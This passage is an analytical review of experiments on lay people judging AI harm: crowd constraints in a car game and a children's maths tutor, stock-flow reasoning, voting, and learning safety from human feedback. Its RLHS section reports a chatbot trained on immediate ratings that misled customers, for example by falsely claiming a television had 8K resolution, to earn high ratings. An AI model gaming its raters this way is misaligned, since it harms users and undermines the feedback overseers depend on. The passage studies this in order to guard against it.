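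(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p* cents.

This is positive only if *p* is below one in six, so a worker who was less than about 83% sure should have refused. Yet 40% of this group approved question 6, almost the same share as among workers with no money at stake. Those who approved it probably felt sure, and the argument against lay judges depends on confident mistakes like this. But the penalty was only five cents, so some workers may not have bothered to check their answer.

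Requiring unanimous approval from a group of workers would catch most of these errors. At the pooled rates, a majority of five randomly chosen workers would approve the fatal move in question 6 about 39% of the time, but all five would approve it less than 2% of the time. All five would still approve the safe move in question 5 about 66% of the time. The rule works here because workers approved the safe move much more often than the harmful one. It would not help with a harmful action that nearly everyone thinks is safe.

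### Moves that might end in a crash

The last two questions involve ice. In question 7, the car moves onto a patch next to a roadblock and has a 25% chance of crashing. In question 8, it enters a row of four patches and crashes only if every patch sends it upwards. Mandel and colleagues put the chance of this at 1.2%, which matches a one-in-three chance on each of the four patches.

Among workers who risked their own pay, 25% called the first of these moves safe and 38% the second. The figures were 39% and 46% among those who risked the next worker's pay, and 31% and 45% among those who risked only the car. Most people refused each move, which Mandel and colleagues regard as wise caution. On question 7, workers who risked their own pay were significantly more cautious than those who risked the next worker's (*p* = .04), but did not differ significantly from those who risked only the car (*p*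 = .37). Mandel and colleagues call the significant difference fairly mild, and it could easily be chance in a study with several such comparisons.

The workers' caution may not have been well aimed. A crash was about 20 times less likely in question 8 than in question 7, but the share of workers who called the move safe rose by only 7 to 14 percentage points. If the bonus had depended on whether the car crashed, approving the move would have lost half a cent on average in question 7 and gained about 0.9 cents in question 8, yet 62% of the own-pay group rejected the move in question 8. Perhaps they could not estimate the chance of a crash, or perhaps they took "safe" to mean that nothing could go wrong. On a real road, a 1.2% chance of a crash at one junction would be far too high, so rejecting the move would be right. The question gave no standard for "safe", so the workers could not know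 which one to apply.

### Inclination and capability

Mandel and colleagues conclude that crowd workers have "both the capability and inclination to make sound long-term judgments" about AI harm. Their results support the claim about inclination well, at least for this game. When the researchers asked about a single move, nearly everyone considered what would happen after it, and it made little difference who would be harmed. This finding was enough to support their next design decision, to ask workers about individual state-action pairs instead of whole sequences.

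The evidence for capability is weaker. Almost everyone judged correctly when the crash was unavoidable at the next choice, but only 56% did when it was one move further away. Participants could see the whole map, had been taught the rules, and faced only a few decisions even on the longest route. Someone judging a tutoring program's hint has none of these advantages and has to guess how a child will react, with nothing like the map to check the guess against.

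The game also tests people's foresight where it is hardly needed, since a planning program with the map and the rules could reject question 6 without human help. A system depends on people's foresight when it has no such map, but in that case people may not have one either. Saunders and colleagues thought that preventing non-local catastrophes takes much more understanding, and Mandel and colleagues present their result as evidence against this kind of pessimism. The result hardly refutes it, since players had gained that understanding from the three practice levels.

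No AI experts took part, so the experiment cannot show whether lay people are worse than experts at looking ahead or just as good. Someone who writes search algorithms is used to following every branch to its end and might do better on question 6, but might also stop a move early when hurrying through a five-minute task for 90 cents.

Mandel and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe CarefulCar as an artificial domain and say they cannot be certain that the result holds for all populations and all tasks. They expect it might be harder to reason through all the possibilities when there are many situations and actions and the harm lies far ahead. All the participants were crowd workers, although the researchers suspect that other people would answer in much the same way. They admit that a few cents are an imperfect stand-in for harm.

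### Harm that builds up

In CarefulCar, one wrong move leads to one crash. Other delayed harm builds up from many small amounts, none of which looks alarming. Psychologists have studied how well people follow such build-ups, though in tasks that have nothing to do with AI. They call the quantity that builds up a stock, and the rates at which it fills and drains its inflow and outflow. If *S* is the stock, *I* the inflow and *O* the outflow, then

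*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ − *O*ₜ.

For example, the water level in a bathtub rises whenever more water comes in than goes out, even if someone is gradually closing the tap.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all the students could read the graph, with 96% correctly finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most left. Only 44% correctly identified when the store held the most people, and only 31% when it held the fewest.

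Neither question requires arithmetic. More people enter than leave until the two lines cross at minute 13, and more leave than enter afterwards, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The area between the lines is clearly larger after the crossing than before it, so the store is emptiest at the end. The most common wrong answer to the first question, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when entries exceeded departures by the largest margin. These students mistook the moment when the store was filling fastest for the moment when it was fullest.

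Cronin and colleagues tested other explanations for this result and found little support for them. A simpler graph with 12 minutes of data produced no significant improvement, and neither did a table or a written list of the same figures. In another experiment, 47 undergraduates were split into three groups, which saw the original graph presented as water in a bathtub, the distance between two cars, or people in a store. All three groups did about equally badly, although with only 13 to 18 people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

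Motivation did not help much either. The researchers told 32 students that they could leave as soon as every answer was right, but would otherwise stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% of them correctly said when the store was fullest, compared with 19% of students without this incentive. The 32 students learned after each attempt which answers were wrong. By the sixth attempt, 81% had answered this question correctly, and the rest never did.

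In the simplest and perhaps most revealing task, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave, and the participant writes down how many are inside after each of five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of these wrote 5 every time.

Cronin and colleagues argue that people use a "correlation heuristic", assuming that a stock has the same shape over time as its inflow. To test this, they gave 282 MIT students graphs of people entering and leaving and asked them to graph the number inside over time. Only 54% drew the right pattern, and 71% of the wrong drawings exactly copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between inflow and outflow.

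A judge who used this shortcut on an AI system could mistake a falling rate of harm for a falling amount. Suppose a program posts fewer misleading claims each day, but still posts them faster than moderators can remove them. A graph of new posts would look reassuring, even though the number in circulation would keep growing. A crowd that used the shortcut on this graph would agree on the wrong answer.

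Some researchers attribute the errors more to the graphs than to the people. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, with varied education and occupations, in which about 80% solved stock-flow problems presented only in words. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier report that replacing line graphs with pictograms also strongly improved performance in an earlier experiment. Using words is evidently not enough by itself, since Cronin and colleagues tried a written list of 24 separate figures and it did not help. But if a better description lets about 80% of ordinary adults solve the problems, the MIT students' low scores do not mean that people cannot understand accumulation. In questions about AI behaviour, the wording and display may matter as much as the choice of judges.

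### Whether education or training helps

Technical education only partly protects people from mistakes about accumulation. All the MIT students in the first department-store experiment had taken calculus, in which accumulation is a central idea, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They did better than the undergraduates elsewhere, but most still failed. They were not AI experts, but their training was probably closer to an AI researcher's than to a typical crowd worker's.

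Knowledge of the field is the other kind of expertise that might help. Doctors constantly judge accumulation, for example when they balance the fluid a patient receives against the fluid the patient loses. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) compared 180 medical students with 180 students who had no medical education. Each student saw the same graph with one of six stories, four of them medical. The table gives the share who correctly said when the stock was highest.

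| Story | Medical students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% |

The medical students did better overall, but their best result was on the department store problem, which requires no medical knowledge. They were not significantly better than the others on the bone, glucose and temperature problems. Medical students with more years of medical education did not do better than those with fewer. Brunstein and colleagues conclude that experience in a field does not strongly predict who will overcome the error. But their medical students had on average only a year and a half of training, and answered online while the others answered on paper. Experienced doctors might do better, particularly with patients rather than graphs.

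Teaching people about accumulation itself seems to work better. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman studied an MIT course on systems that change over time, with two sessions on stocks and flows. Of the 167 students who did the drawing task in the ninth session, 25% drew a wrong pattern, compared with 46% of the previous year's class, who had done the same task on their first day. On the hardest patterns, the error rates were 41% and 64%. Students were not randomly assigned to the two classes, but they had similar backgrounds, and those who had understood stocks at the start of the course were not noticeably more likely to succeed at the end.

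Sterman reports that earlier training studies gave mixed results. In one, students did significantly worse on a stock-and-flow task after a full-semester course than before it. In another, students of system dynamics, engineering students and first-year university students kept simulated rabbit and fox populations in balance about equally often. That study had only 47 participants, so it could not have detected a modest advantage from training.

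These courses taught a way of reasoning, not AI or medicine, and lay judges could learn it too. Sterman's students took their test in the classroom where they had studied the subject, a week after an assignment on it was due. He leaves open how long the skill would last and whether they would recognise a stock outside the course, where nothing would prompt them to look for one. Lungwitz, in *Conquering Stock Flow Failure*, notes that no earlier attempt to improve performance had included a test of long-term effects.

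## An experiment on a real teaching system, and ways to improve lay judgements

Mandel and colleagues also tested lay judges on a system that children use. Riddle Books is an online game that teaches pupils of about eight to eleven to understand arithmetic word problems, and more than 350,000 people have played it. For example, a pupil might read that John has six apples and four grapes and be asked how many pieces of fruit he has. The pupil answers with a diagram that has a block for the apples, a block for the grapes, and a bracket around both for the total. Pupils who get stuck can press a button for a hint.

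The original hints did not seem to help much, so the game's makers showed education specialists the diagrams of pupils who were stuck and asked them to write a new hint for each. They planned to have a reinforcement learning program learn by trial which hint works best in each situation. If the program could try any hint in any situation, it would sometimes tell a child something false or misleading, so the crowd workers had to say where each hint could be used.

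A state is a level of the game together with the pupil's diagram, and an action is a hint. With about 540 states and 100 hints, there are some 54,000 state-action pairs to decide. Very few people know how pupils behave in this particular game, and Mandel and colleagues thought the work needed only basic English and mathematics, so they did not ask teachers to do it. They left writing the hints to specialists. In their 2019 version, they mention that hints written by crowd workers in an earlier project had needed extensive expert filtering and revision.

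In one example from Riddle Books, the hint concerns a block of six that represents the flying cats in the story, but the pupil has already drawn that block, so the correct answer is "no". A worker can see this by comparing the hint with the diagram, without predicting how the pupil will be doing three exercises later. Riddle Books tests people under real conditions but without a long horizon, and CarefulCar did the reverse, so neither experiment shows whether lay people can foresee delayed harm in a real system.

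The example also shows that workers were judging whether a hint *applied*, which is slightly different from whether it was harmful. A hint about a block that is already there may only waste a pupil's time, so some of the approvals counted as mistakes may have been harmless.

### Who decided which answers were right

In effect, the precision figures measure how often crowd workers agreed with one AI researcher, Travis Mandel, the paper's first author. He checked the workers' approvals without knowing which version of the task each had come from. This kept him from favouring one version, but any mistakes he made would affect all the results, and no teacher gave a second opinion.

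Nobody scored a group of experts on the same questions, although it seems likely that an attentive teacher would do better than the crowd.

Mandel checked only the approved pairs, so recall and the base rate of suitable pairs are both unknown. A precision of 27% would be no better than chance if 27% of all pairs were suitable, but almost three times the chance rate if only 10% were.

### Tutorials, known answers and fake gold

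In the basic version, new workers answered three practice questions, with an explanation after each, and then six more. Every task included one hidden check with a known answer, which crowdsourcing researchers call a gold question. Experts usually have to spend time preparing these, but here the researchers could generate them automatically because each hint suited the situation for which a specialist had written it. They discarded the work of anyone who answered "no" to a gold question.

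This check has an obvious gap, because the right answer is always "yes". Someone who approves every hint without reading it will pass.

The results were poor. Only 27% of 37 approvals were correct. The researchers randomly assigned other workers to three alternative versions:

- **More tutorials.** In a worker's first task, all but one of the questions became practice questions with explanations. Precision was 25%, from 28 approvals.
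- **More gold questions.** In the first task, all but one of the questions had known answers, and some of these answers were "no". This closes the gap, but an expert has to prepare the "no" questions. Only six approvals from three workers were left, too few to say much.
- **Fake gold.** The researchers added an invented hint that is never appropriate. It praised the worker for doing well and said how many questions were left in the task. Anyone who approved it as a hint for a child had their work discarded.

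Fake gold also closes the gap, and it takes almost no expert time. Mandel and colleagues add that the diagram changes each time, so the question tests whether workers consider the situation as well as the hint. This is doubtful, since workers can tell that the message is not meant for a child without looking at the diagram. Elsewhere they call it a basic attention check, which seems right, because it removes people who are not reading but passes those who read carefully and misunderstand the mathematics.

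Precision with fake gold was reportedly 61%, significantly higher than in the basic version (*p* = .047) or with more tutorials (*p* = .042). But there were only nine approvals, and no number of correct approvals out of nine gives 61%. The significance levels match six correct approvals, or 67%. If one of those six had been wrong, the comparison with the basic version would have had a *p* of about .13, which is not significant by the usual standard.

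The improvement did not last. With fake gold alone, 30% of 23 approvals were correct in the second experiment, and 24% of 98 in the fourth. Over all three experiments, about 28% of 130 approvals were correct, practically the same as without fake gold. Fake gold may still have helped if the workers had got worse in the meantime, but the later experiments had no group without it for comparison.

In the 2019 version, Mandel and colleagues' best guess is that the score in the fourth experiment was low because bots did some of the work. They had tried to prevent this by requiring workers to have completed 1,000 tasks and to be in the United States, Canada or Singapore. If bots gave many of the answers, the 24% score partly reflects conditions on Mechanical Turk in those years and is weaker evidence of what lay people can judge.

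The 2019 version suggests two reasons why the extra tutorials may have failed. Workers may have thought that the task was mainly for training and that their answers did not matter much, or some may have lacked the time or motivation to learn it. If these explanations are right, the workers lacked effort more than knowledge, which would weaken the case against lay judges. But the comparison uses approvals from only five workers in one group and six in the other. The statistical tests also treat each approval as independent, although a single careless worker could have produced many of the wrong ones.

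### Asking for a reason only when the answer is yes

The most successful change took advantage of the priority on precision. Workers who answered "yes" then had to explain why in at least eight words, written at the reading level of a ten-year-old or above, while those who answered "no" did not have to explain. Mandel and colleagues, who call this one-sided explanation, expected it to make people think harder before approving a hint, and to make "no" the easy choice for people who did not want to think.

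In the second experiment, workers who had both fake gold and one-sided explanation reached a precision of 87%, based on 15 approvals, compared with 30% for fake gold alone (*p* < .01). Two other additions to fake gold seemed to help less. One kept the same diagram throughout a task so that only the hint changed, and the other gave workers a button to skip a question they were unsure about.

The third experiment compared this one-sided design with the more usual two-sided one, in which workers have to explain every answer. Precision was 73% across 11 approvals with one-sided explanation and 45% across 37 approvals with two-sided explanation, but this difference was not significant (*p* = .12). Workers said "yes" in 10.3% of answers with one-sided explanation and 32.5% with two-sided, a highly significant difference.

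These figures can be combined to show what happened to 100 typical answers:

| | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every answer | about 15 | about 18 | about 67 |
| Explain only "yes" | about 7 or 8 | about 3 | about 90 |

Requiring a reason only for approvals removed about five-sixths of the wrong approvals and about half of the correct ones. If people had become lazier and refused pairs at random, both would have fallen by the same proportion and precision would have stayed at 45%. The requirement therefore seems to have stopped bad approvals in particular, though with only 11 approvals this is far from certain. It may not have improved anyone's judgement. People may have noticed their mistakes while writing, or the careless ones may have switched to "no" while only the careful ones went on approving. Either explanation would have the same effect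 on the system that acts on the answers.

Across the two experiments, 21 of the 26 approvals made with one-sided explanation (81%) were correct. If the approvals were independent, the true rate would probably be between 60% and just over 90%. Even at 90%, one approval in ten would be wrong, and the game could show the unsuitable hint to every pupil who drew the same diagram.

Mandel and colleagues say in the 2019 version that constraints of this quality are "not quite ready for direct deployment". They suggest that experts could check the crowd's constraints instead of writing their own. If the crowd approved 10% of pairs, an expert would have to check roughly 5,500 pairs instead of 54,000. Their checks would catch the crowd's wrong permissions but not its wrong refusals, so some good hints would go unused.

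### Rules built from menus

Judging pairs one at a time is expensive, whereas a rule can settle hundreds at once. Workers received 93 cents for a task of about seven questions, so one answer for each of the 54,000 pairs would cost more than $7,000, and five answers for each about $36,000. The educators also expected to keep adding hints, which would create more pairs to judge.

Mandel and colleagues built an interface that lets workers write rules without programming. It shows the worker one hint and the start of a sentence, "The action applies to", which the worker completes by choosing "all states", "no states" or "a state if" from a menu. The last choice opens further menus, based on eight properties of diagrams that the researchers had programmed. For example, the worker can specify that the larger value in the diagram is a bracket. The worker can then press a button to see two real pupils'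 diagrams, one that the rule includes and one that it excludes, which makes it easier to picture what the rule will cover.

Rules with several conditions need brackets. For example, a rule might let a car drive if the road is wet and its tyres resist aquaplaning, or if the road is snowy and its tyres have studs. If read strictly from left to right, this rule would require studded tyres on a wet road too. There are 4,862 ways to bracket a rule with ten conditions, far too many to offer in a menu.

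The interface instead lets the worker choose, each time they add a condition, whether to put it inside or outside the last closing bracket. For the car, the worker first joins "wet" and "aquaplaning-resistant" with AND, and the program puts brackets around them. The worker then adds "OR snowy" outside those brackets. Finally, the worker adds "AND studded" inside the last bracket, next to "snowy", and the program brackets those two together. Mandel and colleagues prove that these choices are enough to build any logical combination of the available properties, up to a limit on length.

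The proof covers the logic but not the choice of properties. Some situations in Riddle Books depended on details that the eight properties could not express, such as the exact position of a bar. People without programming skills can combine the properties, but a programmer still has to choose and code them. If the menus leave out something important, the safe choice is "no states". Mandel and colleagues suggest that designers then send those hints back to people who judge single cases.

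In the fourth experiment, they spent about $109 on each method. Precision was 41% for the rules, based on a random sample of 102 permissions, and 24% for single cases with fake gold, based on a sample of 98 (*p* = .02). The rules also covered far more pairs. Applying the two precision figures to all the permissions gives these estimates:

| | Permissions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cases | 269 | about 65 | about 200 |
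| Menu rules | 1,246 | about 510 | about 735 |

For the same money, the rules produced nearly eight times as many correct permissions, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. This would be a good trade-off if an expert checked them all, but a worse one if the game used them directly.

The comparison has other weaknesses. For technical reasons, the researchers could not assign workers to the two methods at random, and they suspect that people open to more complex work chose the rules. All 1,246 permissions came from seven people, who wrote at most 77 rules between them. One mistaken rule can produce dozens of wrong permissions, so the sample of 102 contains much less than 102 independent pieces of evidence. The check on rule writers had the same gap as the original gold questions. It removed anyone whose rule excluded the situation the hint was written for, but a rule covering "all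 states" would always pass.

The rules also competed only against fake gold, the weaker of the two designs for single cases. The full set of results makes this clear:

| Experiment | Version of the task | Approvals checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 37 | 27% |
| 1 | More tutorials | 28 | 25% |
| 1 | Fake gold | 9 | 61% |
| 2 | Fake gold | 23 | 30% |
| 2 | Fake gold, explain only "yes" | 15 | 87% |
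| 3 | Fake gold, explain only "yes" | 11 | 73% |
| 3 | Fake gold, explain every answer | 37 | 45% |
| 4 | Fake gold | 98 | 24% |
| 4 | Menu rules | 102 | 41% |

Mandel and colleagues did not ask rule writers to justify their rules. Explanations seemed to help a lot with single cases, so this would be an obvious next experiment.

They also sketch how the same interface could limit advertising on Facebook, though they did not test it. Their example is a mother who kept seeing advertisements for things like pushchairs after her baby was stillborn. She asked why Facebook had not used signs such as the many sad reactions to her announcement. A rule could restrict such advertisements to women whose recent posts have few sad reactions. As with the explicit band at the child's party, almost anyone who saw her page next to the advertisement would recognise the harm. Facebook's designers had probably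 never thought of this case. Lay judges may be most useful for harms of this kind, as long as somebody shows them the right examples.

### Combining several judges

All these figures describe individual workers, but a system needs one answer for each pair. Mandel and colleagues propose a majority vote, with a refusal for any pair that nobody has judged. They did not test this. Their single-case data would not have been much use for testing it, because they drew the hints and diagrams at random and two workers would rarely have judged the same pair.

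We can still work out what voting would do under simple assumptions. Suppose that 10% of pairs are safe, and that each worker approves 80% of the safe pairs and 20% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, a worker then approves 80 of the 100 safe ones and 180 of the 900 harmful ones. Precision is 80 / 260, or about 31%, even though the worker judges 80% of all pairs correctly. Harmful pairs are so much more common that a 20% error rate on them produces more wrong approvals than correct ones. This could explain the low scores in Riddle Books.

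Now let five such workers judge each pair independently. The chance that at least three approve is the sum

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵,

where *q* is each worker's chance of approving. For a safe pair, *q* is 0.8 and the sum is 94%. For a harmful pair, *q* is 0.2 and the sum is just under 6%. The table shows what happens under this rule and two stricter ones.

| Rule | Safe pairs approved (recall) | Harmful pairs approved | Precision |
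|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% | 64% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 92% |
| All 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 99% |

A simple majority doubles precision and improves recall, but more than a third of the permissions are still wrong. Requiring four approvals out of five seems a better choice here, especially for designers who care mainly about precision. Over 90% of the permissions it grants are correct, and it loses little recall compared with a single worker.

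Condorcet's jury theorem implies that voting makes a wrong decision more likely when most workers share an error. If 60% of workers would wrongly approve a hint that rests on a common misunderstanding, a majority of five will approve it 68% of the time.

A few such hints are enough to make voting much less precise. Suppose that, in the example above, one harmful pair in ten is deceptive in this way and the rest are as before. The precision of a single worker falls only slightly, from 31% to 27%, but that of a three-out-of-five majority falls from 64% to 47%, and even that of a unanimous vote falls from 99% to 82%. Two crowds whose workers are almost equally precise individually could therefore get very different results from voting.

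To find out whether a crowd shares mistakes, researchers would need to have several people judge the same pairs and then look at the pairs that most of them got wrong. Experts can share mistakes too, especially if they trained in the same way. Three teachers who learned the same wrong theory of how children understand fractions would agree with one another and all be wrong.

### Stopping a robot, or judging a finished run

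Another way to improve lay judgements is to ask people an easier question. In several methods from 2025 and 2026, people watch what a system does and say when it has gone wrong, and a program then works out which situations to avoid. People need little or no foresight to do this. Researchers have tried a similar idea with language models, asking people for feedback on a reply after they have seen its consequences.

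In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask a person to watch recordings of a robot and stop each one as soon as the robot seems unsafe. In one experiment, a small drone had to fly through a gate in a realistic simulation. The person watched recordings of 200 flights and stopped 45 of them when the drone had veered so far off course that it seemed unlikely to get through.

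From these stops, the researchers built a warning system with a statistical guarantee. Suppose there are 30 stops, and the system may miss at most 10% of future flights that the person would stop. In the simplest version, it works like this:

1. For each of the 30 moments at which the person stopped a flight, the program measures how similar it is to the most similar of the other 29. Each moment gets a distance, which is small if another stop looked much the same.
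2. The program sorts the 30 distances and takes the 28th smallest as its threshold.
3. During a new flight, it sounds an alarm whenever the drone's situation is within that distance of any earlier stop.

The guarantee holds because a 31st stop is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of falling within the threshold is at least 28 in 31, or about 90%. The researchers' preferred version also measures the distance to safe situations, which reduces false alarms. On average, the system met the guarantee in their tests with the drone.

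The guarantee concerns agreement with the person who stopped the flights, so the warning system can't be expected to catch a danger that person does not recognise. The guarantee also holds only while new flights resemble the training flights. In a simulation that labelled failures automatically from collisions, the researchers started all the training flights in one half of a room. When more of the later flights began in the other half, which had its own obstacles, the share of missed failures rose well above the 5% target.

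In Feldman and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers stopped all the flights, so no lay people were involved. Most people could probably see a drone missing a gate, but nobody has shown this with the method. When people disagree, the researchers suggest building a separate danger zone from each person's stops and sounding the alarm in either zone. This is like requiring unanimous approval, and it causes unnecessary refusals in the same way.

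Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, ask for even less. The person sees a whole finished run and only says whether it was acceptable. The program then has to work out which steps were to blame. It does this by treating the chance that a run is still acceptable after *T* steps as a product,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T,

in which every factor lies between 0 and 1. With factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.99, for example, the product is about 0.38, and most of the blame falls on the third step. The program learns the factors by comparing many runs. A step that occurs mostly in rejected runs gets a low factor, and one that is also common in accepted runs gets a factor close to 1. The method assumes that a violation is permanent, so nothing the system does later can make a rejected run acceptable.

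This reverses the task in CarefulCar, since people see the consequences and a program traces them back to the move.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from 12 standard control tasks in which a formula hidden from the learning program, rather than a person, decided whether each run was acceptable. Low and colleagues also ran a test with one human annotator, whose background they do not describe. The annotator watched a simulated two-legged runner and marked each run in which it fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, the runner stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods. Each percentage is based on only 30 test runs, and results varied widely between repetitions. Anyone can see that a runner has fallen over, so the test does not show whether the method works for harms that are hard to recognise.

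The researchers also tested the effect of labelling errors by reversing up to 20% of the labels at random. Average unsafe behaviour hardly changed in a task with a simulated walking robot, but it rose from 18 to 49 on the benchmark's scale in a task with a hopping one.

The third method is for crowds whose members want different things. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) starts with people comparing two runs and saying which is better. One driver may prefer speed and another a smooth ride, but both presumably want to avoid a crash. The method learns a range of behaviours that suit the different people, then solves new tasks by combining only those behaviours. Since everyone in the crowd wants to avoid crashes, the combinations should avoid them too.

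Lin and Brown describe each person's score for a step as the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is a penalty of *K* for anything unsafe and zero otherwise. They prove that everyone will prefer any safe run to any unsafe one if

*K* > 2*L* × *m*,

where *L* is the number of steps and *m* is the largest personal score, positive or negative, that a single step can have. In a run of 50 steps worth at most one point each, two runs can differ by at most 100 points on personal grounds, so a penalty above 100 always decides the matter.

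In six simulated tasks, the method cut unsafe behaviour to 2% or 3% of the level of a program that pursued only the task, and it kept over 90% of the task performance of a program that knew the true safety rule. It still worked when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. A simpler method, which learned a single score from everybody, tended to follow the largest group.

Lin and Brown did not use real people in this crowd. They generated every preference from formulas which assumed that all members already knew what was unsafe and cared about it more than anything else. The doubt about lay judges is that real people may not know what is unsafe. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the preferences at random, task performance held up but safety got worse. They did not test errors that most of the crowd shares, such as a common belief that a dangerous manoeuvre is safe.

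All three methods also require people to see something go wrong, or nearly wrong. For drones and walking figures, this can happen in a simulator without harming anyone. A tutoring program would need either simulated or real pupils. Simulated pupils may be no more realistic than the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested, and real pupils would have to see a misleading hint before anyone could mark the lesson as bad.

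## Experiments in which people judge language models

People without AI training already influence how language models behave, because developers train the models on human judgements of their replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe its standard form, which works like this:

1. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
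2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. If reply A scores *d* points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). That is 50% for equal scores and 88% for a lead of two points.
3. Training adjusts the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

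The reward model uses a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would rate any reply the language model might give. Occasional mistakes by individual raters should largely cancel out, but a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for confident answers, will not. Training then pushes the language model towards replies that appeal to that bias.

### Rating advice before its consequences

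Leike and colleagues hoped that people could rate outcomes instead of having to predict them. But someone rating a chatbot's advice usually sees only the advice, and its value depends on what happens when the user follows it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the ratings unreliable and also rewards the model for making users too optimistic.

Suppose the conversation ends at step *k* and the user then acts on it. The benefit to the user over the next *N* steps is

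*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ, summed from *t* = *k* to *t* = *k* + *N*,

where *r*ₜ measures how well step *t* goes for the user, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects the *U* that the user expects. That expectation depends on the user's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training can therefore raise the rating in two ways, by giving advice that turns out well or by making the user expect more than the advice will deliver.

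The proposed remedy is hindsight simulation, in which a real or simulated user decides what to do, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that. The simulator can work out the result without using anything the chatbot said, so a false promise may still influence what the user buys but cannot affect what the user receives in the simulation.

How far ahead the evaluator has to see depends on γ. Liang and colleagues prove that showing *N* steps of consequences leaves out at most

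γᴺ⁺¹ × *R* / (1 − γ)

of the difference between two courses of action, where *R* is the gap between the best and the worst that a single step can bring. With γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps leave out less than 0.5% of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.99, where later events count almost as much as early ones, they leave out up to 60%. A short look at the consequences is therefore enough for harm that comes soon, but it may say little about harm that comes late and matters just as much.

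The main test used simulated online shops. Each shop offered three versions of a product, with eight features that the chatbot could look up but the customer could not. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

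When the researchers trained the small model Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase scored −0.71. When they trained it on ratings given after simulated outcomes, its average rating was 0.41 and the average purchase scored 0.18. In one conversation, a customer bought the cheapest television after a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said it had 8K resolution, although the product list did not specify its resolution.

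A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the ratings for this training instead of people. It played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. In a separate check, it chose the same shop as the majority of 30 human participants in all ten scenarios that the researchers tried. Ten scenarios is a small sample, because a model that agreed with people only 80% of the time would still match them in all ten about one time in nine.

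Liang and colleagues recruited 200 online participants to judge the finished chatbots and gave each person one shopping scenario and one chatbot. The participants chose what to ask, read prepared replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
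|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, their first ratings had no significant correlation with how good the purchase was. Participants could not check what the chatbot told them about a hidden feature, so these ratings don't clearly show poor foresight among lay people. An AI expert could not have checked it either, though one who knew how the chatbot had learned might have trusted it less. Once participants had the missing fact, they rated the chatbot that had misled them much lower. The study supports changing what judges see, but it has little bearing on whether they should be experts. It measured the result of one purchase, which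 participants learned within minutes, so it tested more than the correctness of a reply but did not test long-term safety.

### When the simulation is wrong

Hindsight simulation relies on the simulator, rather than the evaluator, to predict outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do limited damage as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot says, because the chatbot then gains nothing by trying to influence them. They also tried a simulator that predicted outcomes less accurately, the small chatbot's own underlying model. With this simulator, the average purchase score in the same Llama 2 7B experiment fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

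This is reassuring about random errors, but a simulator can be independent of the chatbot and still always overlook the same harm. Evaluators would then approve the harmful advice, perhaps with more confidence than before, because they would think they had seen how it turned out. Liang and colleagues did not test a simulator with this kind of error. It is fairly unlikely in a shop, where anyone with the product list can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can look up what a year of advice about a marriage will do.

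Even a correct simulation can mislead if it leaves something out. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the options had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome covered only the product bought, so an evaluator would have seen a satisfied customer without learning about the cheaper machine.

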